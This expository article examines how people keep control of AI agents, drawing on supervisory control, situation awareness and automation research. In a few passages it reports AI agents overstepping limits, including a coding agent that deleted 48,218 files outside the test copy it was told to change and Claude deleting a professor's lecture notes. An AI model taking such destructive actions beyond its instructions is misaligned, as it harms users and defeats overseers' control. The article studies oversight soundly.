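# Anticipating and understanding AI systems as conditions of human control

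## What it means for a person to control an AI system

A person controls an AI system when they can make its behaviour follow their decisions, which includes being able to stop or redirect it in time. Engineers have studied for decades how people keep control of the autopilots, power plants and remote robots they supervise. The same problem now affects office workers and programmers who hand whole tasks to software that writes code, sorts mail or moves files.

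Many researchers hold that a person overseeing an AI system, whether a trained operator or whoever started the task, needs two kinds of knowledge to control it. One is anticipatory awareness, a correct expectation of what the system will do next and with what consequences. This term is not standard, and researchers instead use "projection", "mode awareness" and "predictability". The other is system understanding, a working knowledge of how the system produces its behaviour, what it can do and where it fails.

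### Supervisory control

Much of the vocabulary comes from the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020), a reprinted essay that follows the field up to 1985, traces how people moved away from the physical task in six stages. In the first, the operator works on the task by hand. In the second, displays and controls come between the operator and the task. The third adds a computer that arranges the information and carries out fixed commands. In the fourth, the computer has its own sensors and motors and can correct its course for short periods without help. In the fifth, the computer is at a distance from the person, and in the sixth, one person looks after several such processes at once.

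*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, strictly defines supervisory control as an arrangement in which a person sets the starting conditions for a computer, adjusts it from time to time and receives information from it, while the computer runs the process through its own sensors and effectors. The supervisor has five functions. Planning is deciding what to give the computer and when to shut it down. Teaching, which the report calls "instructing", is turning the plan into commands. Monitoring is watching the automatic work and adjusting its settings while it continues. Intervening is interrupting the process to switch tasks or to take over by hand in an emergency. Learning is using the experience to plan better next time. A pilot on a long flight does all five: she chooses a route, enters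 it into the autopilot, watches the instruments, disconnects the autopilot if the aircraft strays, and remembers the episode when she plans the next flight.

These functions form loops of different lengths. Monitoring and small adjustments follow each other within moments, an intervention leads back to new instructions after a longer delay, and the lessons of a run reach the planning stage last. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) adds a function between monitoring and intervening, which is discovering that the machine has failed or finished its task. This distinction is useful because a person can monitor a machine for a long time without noticing either.

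Sheridan and Hennessy call the ability to predict the consequences of actions "fundamental to the notion of control". They expect this ability to reside partly in a computer's model of the process and partly in the operator's mental model, the picture of a system that a person uses to explain and predict it. Anticipatory awareness requires both definite expectations and calibration, the match between expectation and truth. Sheridan measured knowledge as a reduction in entropy, or uncertainty. A person who starts with four equally likely possibilities and becomes certain of one gains log₂ 4 − log₂ 1 = 2 bits, even if the choice is wrong, so Sheridan treated calibration as a separate quantity.

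### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, acts, looks at the result and adjusts, repeating until it finishes or needs a person's input. An agent's behaviour depends on the model, the instructions and guardrails around it, the tools it can call, and the files or websites it can reach. A chatbot's bad advice has no effect until a person acts on it, whereas an agent may carry out a bad decision without waiting for a person.

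Suppose a firm's shared drive is nearly full, and the office manager tells an agent to free some space. The agent can read files, delete them, or archive them by moving them to cheaper storage, from which anyone can retrieve them. In Sheridan's terms, the manager has planned by deciding to hand over the job, and taught by writing a one-line request. The agent works out for itself which files to remove, in what order, and how to judge whether a file is useless.

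*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) points out that Sheridan's framework was developed for machines that carried out people's goals or instructions, whereas coding agents have more freedom in how they do a task. The researchers watched 19 experienced developers supervise coding agents on their own projects and asked each to draw the process. The resulting framework keeps Sheridan's categories of planning, monitoring and teaching, though teaching now tends to come after review. It adds waiting, reviewing, fixing by hand and updating reusable guidance for the agent. Participants had seen Sheridan's framework before they drew anything, so the overlap is weaker support for it than it looks, but that exposure is less likely to explain the additions.

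Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, see monitoring as the main difficulty. Their example is a secretary agent that handles dozens of messages an hour. If its owner reviews every reply, she loses the time she meant to save, but checking only overall patterns is too coarse to protect, for example, a confidence she owes to one correspondent. They propose moving much of the work to rules set in advance, which they call anticipatory oversight. This differs from an overseer anticipating the system's next action.

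### Approving each action, or watching with the power to stop

Human oversight is only one of several means of controlling an AI system. It means watching the system in use and intervening to reduce risk. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight in similar terms, as a deliberate activity, and judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

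Control does not always need an overseer. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of fuel injector pumps, which work too fast for anyone to supervise. Engineers set strict limits beforehand, which works because they can formalise the situations in which the limits must hold. A firm could likewise bar its agent from deleting anything, though the agent would then free less space. The firm would find it much harder to formalise whether a particular file is safe to delete.

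Manheim and Homewood use "control" and "oversight" differently from most of the oversight literature. In their usage, control happens before or during operation and is meant to prevent failures, while oversight is part of governance or happens afterwards, and is meant to detect and remedy failures. The disagreement is largely about terminology. They also hold that oversight can prevent harm only where someone can exercise control.

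A person can oversee a running agent in two basic ways. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' report of a 2025 research seminar, distinguishes approving a system's output ("in the loop") from monitoring the system with the possibility of intervening ("on the loop"). Agents implement the first through permission prompts, which ask the overseer to approve a single action before it runs. The office manager would see a file name and a question, and the agent would wait for her answer. Because the prompt shows her the next action, she doesn't have to anticipate it, but she must still work out its consequences. If she lets the agent run and only watches, she must also anticipate the action and reach the stop button before it takes effect.

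Approval is a weak control when the drive holds thousands of files. Anthropic reports that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts, and offers as an alternative a plan preview, which shows the intended steps before the agent takes them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) explains what this means for rating such systems: when approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its settings suggest.

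Experienced users seem to shift from approving an agent's actions to monitoring them. According to Anthropic usage figures relayed by Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while people with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in roughly 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Resilient Cyber interprets this as a deliberate change of strategy, which may well be right, but the figures do not show whether the interruptions came in time.

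Some AI agents are hard to interrupt. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. With five agents, users could not easily intervene or steer after sending a request.

### Four conditions of effective oversight

An overseer needs more than a working stop button. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the purpose of oversight and call an overseer effective if and only if four conditions hold. Langer and colleagues adopt the same four conditions in their seminar report.

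The overseer must have causal power, the ability to make a sufficient difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that malfunctions gives them only a "pseudo-option". They must also have epistemic access, which Sterz and colleagues define as sufficient knowledge of the overseer's decision situation. They need self-control, the ability to decide for any available course of action and follow through with it. They lose it when the job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Finally, they need fitting intentions, the wish to do the job properly. An office manager who would be glad to see a rival's files disappear lacks fitting intentions, even if she knows the agent well.

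On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens, so effectiveness consists of responsibility plus fitting intentions. The conditions also affect one another. For example, severe time pressure can reduce a person's knowledge, and if they have only a fraction of a second to override an output, it can reduce their causal power too.

According to Sterz and colleagues, epistemic access usually includes knowing what the system is doing, what state it is in, which risks and benefits are possible, what means of influence exist, what effects an intervention would have, and which of those effects are most desirable. Anticipatory awareness and system understanding are two parts of this. To see that a risk is imminent, the overseer has to anticipate the system's next actions and their results. To know what can go wrong with this kind of system and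 how it will respond to an interruption, the overseer has to understand how it works. An overseer can have one without the other. A manager who has watched the agent archive old files fifty times may correctly predict that it will do so again without knowing why. Another may know the agent's weaknesses well but not notice which folder it has just opened. A manager with both kinds of knowledge would still need to learn separately which files matter to the firm.

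The four conditions are a definition supported by an argument, and no experiment could establish them by itself. The argument that an overseer needs knowledge is persuasive, because a person who cannot tell that harm is near, or which action would prevent it, can prevent it only by luck. But the word "sufficient" does not specify how much knowledge is needed. Sterz and colleagues leave this open deliberately because contexts differ, and they allow that an overseer may know enough while being ignorant of some aspects of the situation. Gaube and colleagues describe what happens when an organisation gets the amount wrong. People are then responsible for preventing harm without the means to prevent it, and everyone else has an illusion of human control.

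### What the office manager would have to know

The shared drive might contain a folder called "Old scans" that nobody has opened for four years, but which holds the only copies of signed contracts that the firm is legally required to keep. An agent that assumes old files are useless will choose to delete this folder early. To prevent the loss, the manager needs to know several things, most of which are of little use if learned late.

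| When | What she has to know | Kind of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent starts | It judges files by age and may miss their legal importance | System understanding |
| Before the agent starts | The drive holds contracts that the firm must keep | Knowledge of the firm |
| Before the agent starts | Whether its delete command sends files to a recycle bin or erases them | System understanding |
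| Before the deletion runs | The next step is deletion, not archiving, and it includes "Old scans" | Anticipatory awareness |
| Before the deletion runs | No other copy exists, so the loss will be permanent | Anticipatory awareness |
| While the deletion runs | How to stop the agent, and whether stopping it spares the remaining files | System understanding |
| Afterwards | Which files have gone, and how long she has to restore them | Knowledge of what happened |

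The interval in the middle of the table can be very short. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* (2026) relays a developer's account, since removed from Reddit, of a coding agent that deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. Cross's *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (2026) reports that the agent had instructions to change only a test copy. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which are folders that point to other folders elsewhere on the disk. If the account is accurate, watching the screen would have saved some of the files at best. The developer needed to know beforehand that a deletion inside the test copy could follow a junction to files outside it.

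Other safeguards can make up for missing knowledge. Cross also reports that on 4 November 2026, while renumbering pages, Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. The files were recovered only because the storage service Dropbox kept earlier versions where the agent could not reach them, a safeguard that did not depend on anyone foreseeing the deletion.

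A person can also control a machine while understanding very little of it. In the simplest case Sheridan and Hennessy describe, an elevator operator sees a passenger about to step in and presses the button that reopens the doors. The operator has to expect the doors to close, but does not need to know anything about the relays that close them. It is an open question whether the overseer of an AI agent can manage with so little understanding, or must both anticipate and understand the system to control it. If both are necessary, the practical question is whether people can gain that knowledge about a system that chooses its own steps early enough to act.

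## Situation awareness in aviation and process control

Pilots, air traffic controllers and plant operators also have to learn enough about a changing situation in time to act on it. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied how well they do this, using the term situation awareness. Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, gave the most widely cited account of the concept in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). Her model has three levels. Perception (Level 1) is noticing the things that matter and their current state. Comprehension (Level 2) is understanding what they mean together for the person's goals. Projection (Level 3) is predicting how they will develop in the near future.

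### The three levels in an air traffic conflict

Suppose a controller's radar screen shows two airliners at 33,000 feet, each flying at 480 knots, or eight nautical miles a minute. One is heading east, 40 miles from the point where their routes cross, and the other is heading north, 42 miles from it. If the controller has read these values correctly, she has Level 1 awareness. She must keep the aircraft at least five miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and she reaches Level 2 when she sees that they are in conflict. At Level 3 she expects that, if neither changes course, they will break the five-mile limit in a little under five minutes and pass about a mile and a half apart, so she has time to tell one of them to climb.

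The levels build on each other, but people do not always go through them in order. A controller who expects a conflict at this crossing will look there first, so projection can guide perception. Mental models help with the two higher levels. If the controller knows how slowly a fully loaded airliner climbs, she can judge whether an instruction given now will open a gap of 1,000 feet in time. Endsley treats situation awareness as a state of knowledge, separate from the process of acquiring it and from the decision that follows, so the controller could foresee the conflict and still tell the wrong aircraft to climb.

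In these occupations, situation awareness is mainly awareness of the outside world. A pilot keeps track of position, terrain, traffic, weather and fuel, and a plant operator keeps track of pressures, temperatures and flows. The automation is only one of the things they track. For example, a pilot has to know what the autopilot is currently set to do, which cockpit researchers study separately as mode awareness. Anticipatory awareness of an AI system is Level 3 situation awareness with the system itself as the main object. Writers on AI safety use "situational awareness" in a different sense, to mean a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested.

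### How often each level fails

In *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation* (1996), Debra Jones and Endsley counted failures at each level of situation awareness. They found 262 errors in 143 incidents that aviation staff had voluntarily reported to a NASA safety database.

| Level | Share of errors | Most frequent causes |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 76.3% | Not observing data that were available (35.1%); data not available (13.0%); data hard to detect (11.1%) |
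| Comprehension | 20.3% | Missing or poor mental model (6.9%); wrong mental model (6.5%); relying too much on usual values (4.6%) |
| Projection | 3.4% | Expecting a current trend to continue too far (1.1%) |

The last row does not show that anticipation rarely goes wrong or rarely matters. A controller who misreads an altitude will also fail to foresee the conflict, but the underlying error is one of perception. Voluntary reports also depend on what people noticed about their own mistakes, and overlooking a reading is probably easier to remember than failing to think ahead. The analysis does show that many errors began before any difficult reasoning was needed, when someone did not look at information that was in front of them.

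### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

When people overlook things, giving more of their work to a machine and asking them to watch it can make matters worse. Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*. She was a psychologist writing mainly about process plants, where operators had gone from running the process by hand to supervising automatic controllers. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, usually monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

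Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without practice. When moving a process to a new setting, an experienced operator makes few adjustments and the output goes smoothly to its target, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings back and forth. Bainbridge argued that after a long period of monitoring, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. By the time the operator takes over, something has probably also gone wrong and the process needs unusual actions. If a reading then looks strange, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their own last adjustment was clumsy.

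The operator also needs two kinds of knowledge, which correspond roughly to system understanding and situation awareness. The first is long-term knowledge of how the process behaves, which lets the operator work out what to do in a situation nobody has met before. Bainbridge held that people develop this knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and that they retain little from classroom teaching without practice. She feared that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would not have. There is now a similar worry about people who oversee AI agents.

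The second kind is a running picture of the current state of the process. It consists mostly of predictions and decisions the operator has already made, rather than raw readings. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. An operator who has just been called to the controls by an alarm doesn't have it and must act on minimal information. In cars the delay is shorter but still matters. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, cite research in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking over an automated vehicle. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 750 metres in that time.

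Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of monitoring in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An automatic alarm can replace the human monitor, but someone must then notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

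Bainbridge's most serious objection to having people monitor computers applies even to an operator whose attention never wanders. A computer decides faster than a person and takes more variables into account, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the plant uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough, it is unclear what standard the operator should use. Bainbridge concluded that such a monitor "has been given an impossible task". *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her related point that monitoring takes skill, because an unskilled person would not know what to look for.

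Bainbridge offered partial remedies. Where stopping the process is cheap and safe, the system should shut itself down. Otherwise, operators could run the process by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. A failure that develops within seconds requires an automatic response. If none is possible and the consequences would be unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. The most reliable systems may need the greatest spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work. Bainbridge argues from other people's studies and reports no experiment of her own. The half-hour limit comes from studies of displays on which almost nothing happens, and may not apply to busier ones.

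### Experiments on the out-of-the-loop problem

The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill in people who watch automation instead of doing the task. Endsley and Esin Kiris tested for it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Their participants worked on a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. The experiment compared five ways of dividing the work, which MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, summarises in a report on aviation automation. In the first, the person decided and acted alone. In the second, the system made suggestions. In the third, the system decided and acted, but only with the person's agreement, much as an AI agent does under permission prompts. In the fourth, the system acted unless the person vetoed its decision. In the fifth, the person had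 no part in the task.

The expert system then failed, and participants had to make the decisions themselves. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Full automation reduced situation awareness the most, and intermediate levels of automation reduced it less. People using automation could still report the basic data but had a weaker grasp of what the data meant. Endsley and Kiris therefore thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing of information. On this explanation, an operator may look at the right display throughout and still lose track of the situation because she has not had to use what she sees to make decisions.

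In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber examined the effects of automating different parts of a task. Thirty people performed a simulated control task in which the computer could help to monitor displays, generate options, choose one or carry it out. When the computer was working normally, performance improved most if it carried out the actions. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

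Experiments of this kind gave mixed results, so Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis in 2014. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarised and defended the meta-analysis in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). The degree of automation (DOA) rises when a machine takes on more stages of a task (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) or does more within a stage.

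Few of the original studies had published effect sizes, so the team worked with rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated and then by result, treating statistically insignificant differences in results as ties. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to +1. Without ties, tau is the number of pairs of conditions that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. They then averaged the values across experiments.

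| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on taking over after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to improve routine performance and slightly reduce workload, but make failures harder to recover from. The team called this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The evidence on situation awareness was less consistent than the average suggests. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four, and rose in two, including Endsley and Kaber's.

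Six of the experiments compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose or carried out the action. The averages in these six were more extreme, at +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. The team concluded that if recovery matters, people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. This is plausible and agrees with Endsley and Kiris's explanation, but only two of the six experiments appear to have measured recovery, so the −0.90 is weak evidence for a sharp boundary between analysing information and choosing actions. If the boundary is real, AI agents fall on the side where recovery is worse, since people use them to choose actions.

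The US National Academies report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) applies this research to AI. It expects AI that helps people understand events to cause the least trouble, and AI that takes over a whole function, from gathering data to acting, to cause the most. It finds that intermediate levels of automation improve awareness compared with full automation, but generally not enough to overcome the out-of-the-loop problem. It also notes that people often automate a task so that they can do something else. A clear display doesn't help an overseer who is busy elsewhere until something draws her attention back to it.

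### Whether the results apply to real control rooms

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the lumberjack effect among professional operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Crews tested the plant's pressure relief system by hand and with three increasing degrees of automation from a computerised procedure system. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation handled the fault no worse and had better situation awareness on the study's measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

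Wickens and colleagues replied that the valve had failed while the automation kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, and working automation might well help people cope with a broken valve. They also objected to the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The study had few crews and did not measure routine performance, and the operators' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop as automation increased. The first objection seems to defeat the claim that this study refutes the effect. The result is still useful, because an overseer has to deal with faults in the plant as well as in the automation.

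Jamieson and Skraaning also argue more generally that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers cannot deduce how a plant crew will perform from averages of laboratory results. In later work, Skraaning and Jamieson examined several airline accidents and argued that automation failure in such settings is more complicated than experiments allow for. A study of railway signallers gives the sceptics some support. Balfe's *Impact of Automation* reports that workload fell as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted running, and that performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. But a disrupted train service is again different from failed automation. The out-of-the-loop problem has reasonable experimental support for novices whose automation breaks down suddenly, but Wickens and colleagues themselves call the question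 open for trained crews in complex settings.

### The dispute over the concept

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a more basic criticism in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004). They argued that situation awareness is a folk model, an everyday notion that names a problem without explaining it. An investigator may say that a crew flew into a mountain because they had lost situation awareness, and then cite the crash as evidence that they had lost it. This reasoning is circular, and no accident could count against it. They also objected that people stretch the term to cover very different failures.

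The criticism is fair for many accident reports, and it also applies to part of the research. The 2014 meta-analysis counted some errors, such as failing to respond when the automation gave no alert, as evidence of poor awareness. Its finding that awareness and performance decline together therefore follows partly from how it measured awareness. The criticism applies less to the experiment by Endsley and Kiris, because they questioned participants about the situation separately from timing their decisions.

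Endsley's defence relies on such separate measures. If researchers measure awareness independently of the outcome, it may fail to predict the outcome, so the concept can be refuted. She later published a meta-analysis in which measures of awareness predicted performance well. Jonathan Bakdash and colleagues (2020) objected that she had included only positive and statistically significant correlations, which guaranteed the result. Endsley justified this by noting that not every measure of awareness is relevant to performance, but that is not a reason to select measures by their results. Without this filter, Bakdash and colleagues found a smaller average effect, so awareness is still linked to performance, but less strongly than Endsley reported.

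Neville Stanton and colleagues accept that situation awareness is a useful concept, but in *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (2006) they attribute it to the whole team and its equipment rather than to individuals. In air traffic control, the radar holds the altitudes, the flight plan holds the intended route, and a colleague in the next sector knows what traffic is coming. Nobody has the complete picture or needs it, as long as each piece reaches the right person in time. An investigator who takes this view will check whether information failed to pass among people and equipment before blaming an individual for inattention.

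Endsley replied in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015) that displays and documents contain information but are not aware of anything. In her account, each team member needs the awareness that their own job requires, and members need to share it only where their jobs overlap. Much of this disagreement is about the word "awareness", but the two views are useful for different purposes. In the shared drive example, the firm's backup records might show that no second copy of "Old scans" exists. On Stanton's view, the firm as a whole is then aware of this, and an investigator would ask why the information did not reach the office manager. Endsley's view makes clear that the office manager, the only person able to stop the agent, has no reason to do so until the information arrives.

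## Anticipating what a system will do next

The office manager could save the "Old scans" folder if she had anticipatory awareness, which here means knowing that the agent is about to delete it and that the deletion will be permanent. An air traffic controller can predict where two airliners will be from their speeds and headings, because planes hold their course and speed until someone tells them to change. An AI agent chooses its own next step, so its past actions are a weaker guide to what it will do next.

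Predicting what an AI system will do helps a person control it only if the prediction distinguishes between outcomes that call for different decisions. A manager who expects an AI agent to "do something about the old folders" will be right, but she still won't know whether to intervene, because she would let it archive the folders but not delete them. The prediction must also come early enough to act on, and it must depend on the case in front of her. If she assumes that the agent will archive every folder, she may be right about most of them but won't step in when it is about to delete one.

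Some systems behave partly at random. Suppose an agent archives seven out of ten old folders and deletes the rest, with no pattern that anyone can find. The best its user can do is expect a 70% chance that it will archive the next folder. Her uncertainty, measured by the entropy that Sheridan adopted from Claude Shannon's information theory, is then 0.88 bits, compared with 1 bit if she thought both actions equally likely. Her expectation is perfectly calibrated, but she knows little more than someone who is guessing. Training would not help her, and she could do better only if the agent showed its choice before acting on it.

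### Actions, courses, consequences and failures

An overseer can form expectations about four things. The most immediate is the next action, such as deleting "Old scans". A permission prompt shows this directly. Without a prompt, the manager has to infer the action from what the agent is doing and what she knows about the agent.

She can also anticipate the course of many actions. She might know that the agent will work from the oldest folder to the newest and stop when a fifth of the drive is free. This is often more useful than knowing the next action, because she then knows which folders are at risk and roughly how long she has to step in. She can know this without knowing which folder comes next. If she only reviews actions one at a time, she may approve fifty of them without noticing where they are leading.

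The consequences of an action depend partly on things outside the agent. Deleting a folder, for example, is harmless if another copy exists but serious if none does. In the incident with the 48,218 deleted files, the hard part was foreseeing how far the deletion would reach.

Finally, an overseer may need to anticipate when the system will fail or hand the task back. The agent might stop at a password-protected folder and wait for an answer while the manager is in a meeting. It might also run out of archive space and carry on with deletions, which is worse because nothing alerts her to the change. An overseer who knows when this will happen can prepare for it, as Bainbridge's plant operators did before a shift.

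### Predictability, reliability and trust

*Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) submitted to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, distinguishes a system's predictability from its reliability. Predictability is a measure of how the system will perform in a particular circumstance, while reliability is a measure of how often it fails. People often call a system predictable when they mean that it is reliable.

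Suppose the agent clears 1,000 folders and makes a serious mistake in ten of them, which makes it 99% reliable. If the manager knows that the mistakes all occur among the 40 folders of scanned documents, she can check only those. If she doesn't, she has to check all 1,000 or accept the losses. A much less reliable agent could be easier to control. If it deletes every file over three years old, including contracts, it makes many mistakes, but the manager can foresee all of them and move the contracts first.

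The ICRC also distinguishes narrow predictability, which is knowing the process by which a system carries out its task, from broad predictability, which is knowing the outcome. The narrow sense is close to system understanding, and the broad sense to anticipating consequences. A person can have narrow predictability without broad predictability. According to the ICRC's full report, existing autonomous weapons generally run on simple rules, so an engineer can know exactly how one works. But objects in the surroundings trigger the attack, so the user does not know the specific target or the exact time and place. Machine learning makes the process unpredictable too.

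The ICRC's partial remedy is to restrict such a system's task, its surroundings, the area it covers and how long it operates. A ship's crew, for example, may switch on an automatic missile defence for a short period at sea, where few civilians are nearby. The crew still can't foresee each shot, but they know much more about what the shots could hit. Setting such limits in advance is a way to keep control without foreseeing individual actions.

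Trust is an attitude, roughly a willingness to rely on a system, and it may have little to do with knowing what the system will do. A manager may trust an agent because a colleague recommended it, without knowing how it will treat her folders. Another manager may distrust the agent because she knows exactly which folders it will delete.

Anticipating what the system will do also differs from projecting what will happen in the outside world. The manager may foresee that auditors will ask for the contracts next month and still not expect the agent to delete them today. She needs both pieces of knowledge to see the full harm, but she learns about the audit from her work and about the deletion from the agent's display or from experience with the agent.

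### Surprises in the cockpit

Aviation researchers studied this problem after airlines introduced "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replaced many of the dials. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989) describes Earl Wiener's three-year study of crews at two US airlines who flew one such aircraft, the Boeing 757. Wiener found that pilots most often asked what the automation was doing, why it had done that, and what it would do next. The first question concerns mode awareness, the second concerns system understanding, and the third concerns anticipatory awareness.

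About 55% of the pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them. Researchers call these unexpected actions automation surprises. Only about 20% of these pilots agreed that the automation had modes and features they did not understand. The gap suggests either that people can understand a system and still fail to anticipate it, or that they overestimate how well they understand it.

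Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University followed up these answers with studies of the Boeing 737-300's flight management system, which they collected for NASA in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993). Pilots enter a route with altitudes and speeds into this computer, which then flies the aircraft along the route. They can also turn knobs on a separate panel to set a single heading or altitude. The system has many modes and can change mode without a command from the pilot, either when the aircraft reaches a target or when the computer acts to prevent an unsafe speed.

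Sarter and Woods first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. Besides rating Wiener's statements, the pilots described surprises they had experienced. In 25 reports, the pilots could not picture the descent path the computer had calculated, so they sometimes could not anticipate or understand what the computer did to stay on it. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded.

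One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They did not enter the new cruising altitude in the computer. When they reached the descent point shown on the display, the aircraft kept flying level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots. After the pilots worked out the cause and started the descent, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its path, which set off an alert at air traffic control. The crew did not anticipate that the descent would fail to start, and they may not have expected the steep dive either.

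Other surprises took longer to appear. A pilot who lowered the cruising speed on one page of the computer might assume that the descent page would change too. But that page kept the old speed, so much later in the flight, the aircraft sped up at the start of the descent when the pilot expected it to slow down.

Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learn to fly the aircraft in 15 simulator sessions. The crews soon mastered the standard procedures. In later sessions, their mistakes and questions mostly concerned how the system's parts worked together. Some pilots could describe what the automatic throttle does during a normal takeoff but could not use this knowledge when they had to abandon a takeoff.

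The researchers then designed an experiment based on the difficulties they had found. Twenty airline pilots each flew a one-hour simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the aircraft on regular flights and averaged about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits, and six were finishing their training. An instructor played the co-pilot and the air traffic controller. During quiet periods, the researchers asked the pilots what the system would do in various situations. They also made some equipment fail.

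Most pilots handled the routine tasks well, and fewer than six had trouble with any of the main ones. They did much worse when they had to anticipate what the system would do next.

| What the pilots had to foresee | How many did |
|---|---|
| If they abandon the takeoff at 40 knots, the automatic throttle will push the levers forward again unless they disconnect it | 4 of 20 disconnected it without prompting, and one of them did not know why |
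| The full sequence of modes on the display during the takeoff run | 1 of 20 |
| The altitude at which the mode for breaking off a landing becomes available | 5 of 20 |
| If the aircraft climbs too steeply in one mode, the computer will switch to another | 9 of 14 experienced pilots, none of the 6 trainees |
| Where an automatic descent will end | 12 of 20 for one type of descent, 9 of 20 for the other |
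| What happens if the aircraft loses the radio beam guiding it down to the runway | 54% for a loss above 1,500 feet, 15% for a loss below it |

The throttle question tests whether pilots can anticipate the system's next action, the descent question tests whether they can anticipate its course, and the last row tests their knowledge of a failure. Pilots had trouble with all three. When the researchers cut off the radio beam, some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. The only sign was that some markings had disappeared, which is easy to overlook.

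Sarter and Woods attribute these difficulties partly to weak feedback from the displays and partly to gaps in the pilots' mental models. Each makes the other worse, because pilots who get little feedback have few chances to discover that their mental models are wrong. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots could avoid running into the gaps for years by using only the few modes they knew well.

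The experienced pilots also seemed to choose modes that were easier to keep track of when time was short. To join a new course at low altitude, 93% of them used the simple panel, while 83% of the trainees programmed the computer. The main reason is probably that the panel takes less time and attention. Its modes also tend to respond only to what the pilot has just entered, without starting a series of actions on their own, so the pilot has less to anticipate.

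These studies are good evidence that trained professionals can operate an automated system for hundreds of hours without being able to say what it will do in unusual conditions. They are weaker evidence of how often this causes trouble. Pilots who remembered a surprise were probably more likely to return the questionnaire, and the experiment concentrated on known difficulties. Several of its questions also asked pilots to describe what they would do. A few said they would hold the throttle levers back by hand, which might have worked, but Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots who did not expect the levers to move would think of it. The experiment had no comparison group with a better display, so it can't show how much of the problem the display caused.

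### A formal test of a display

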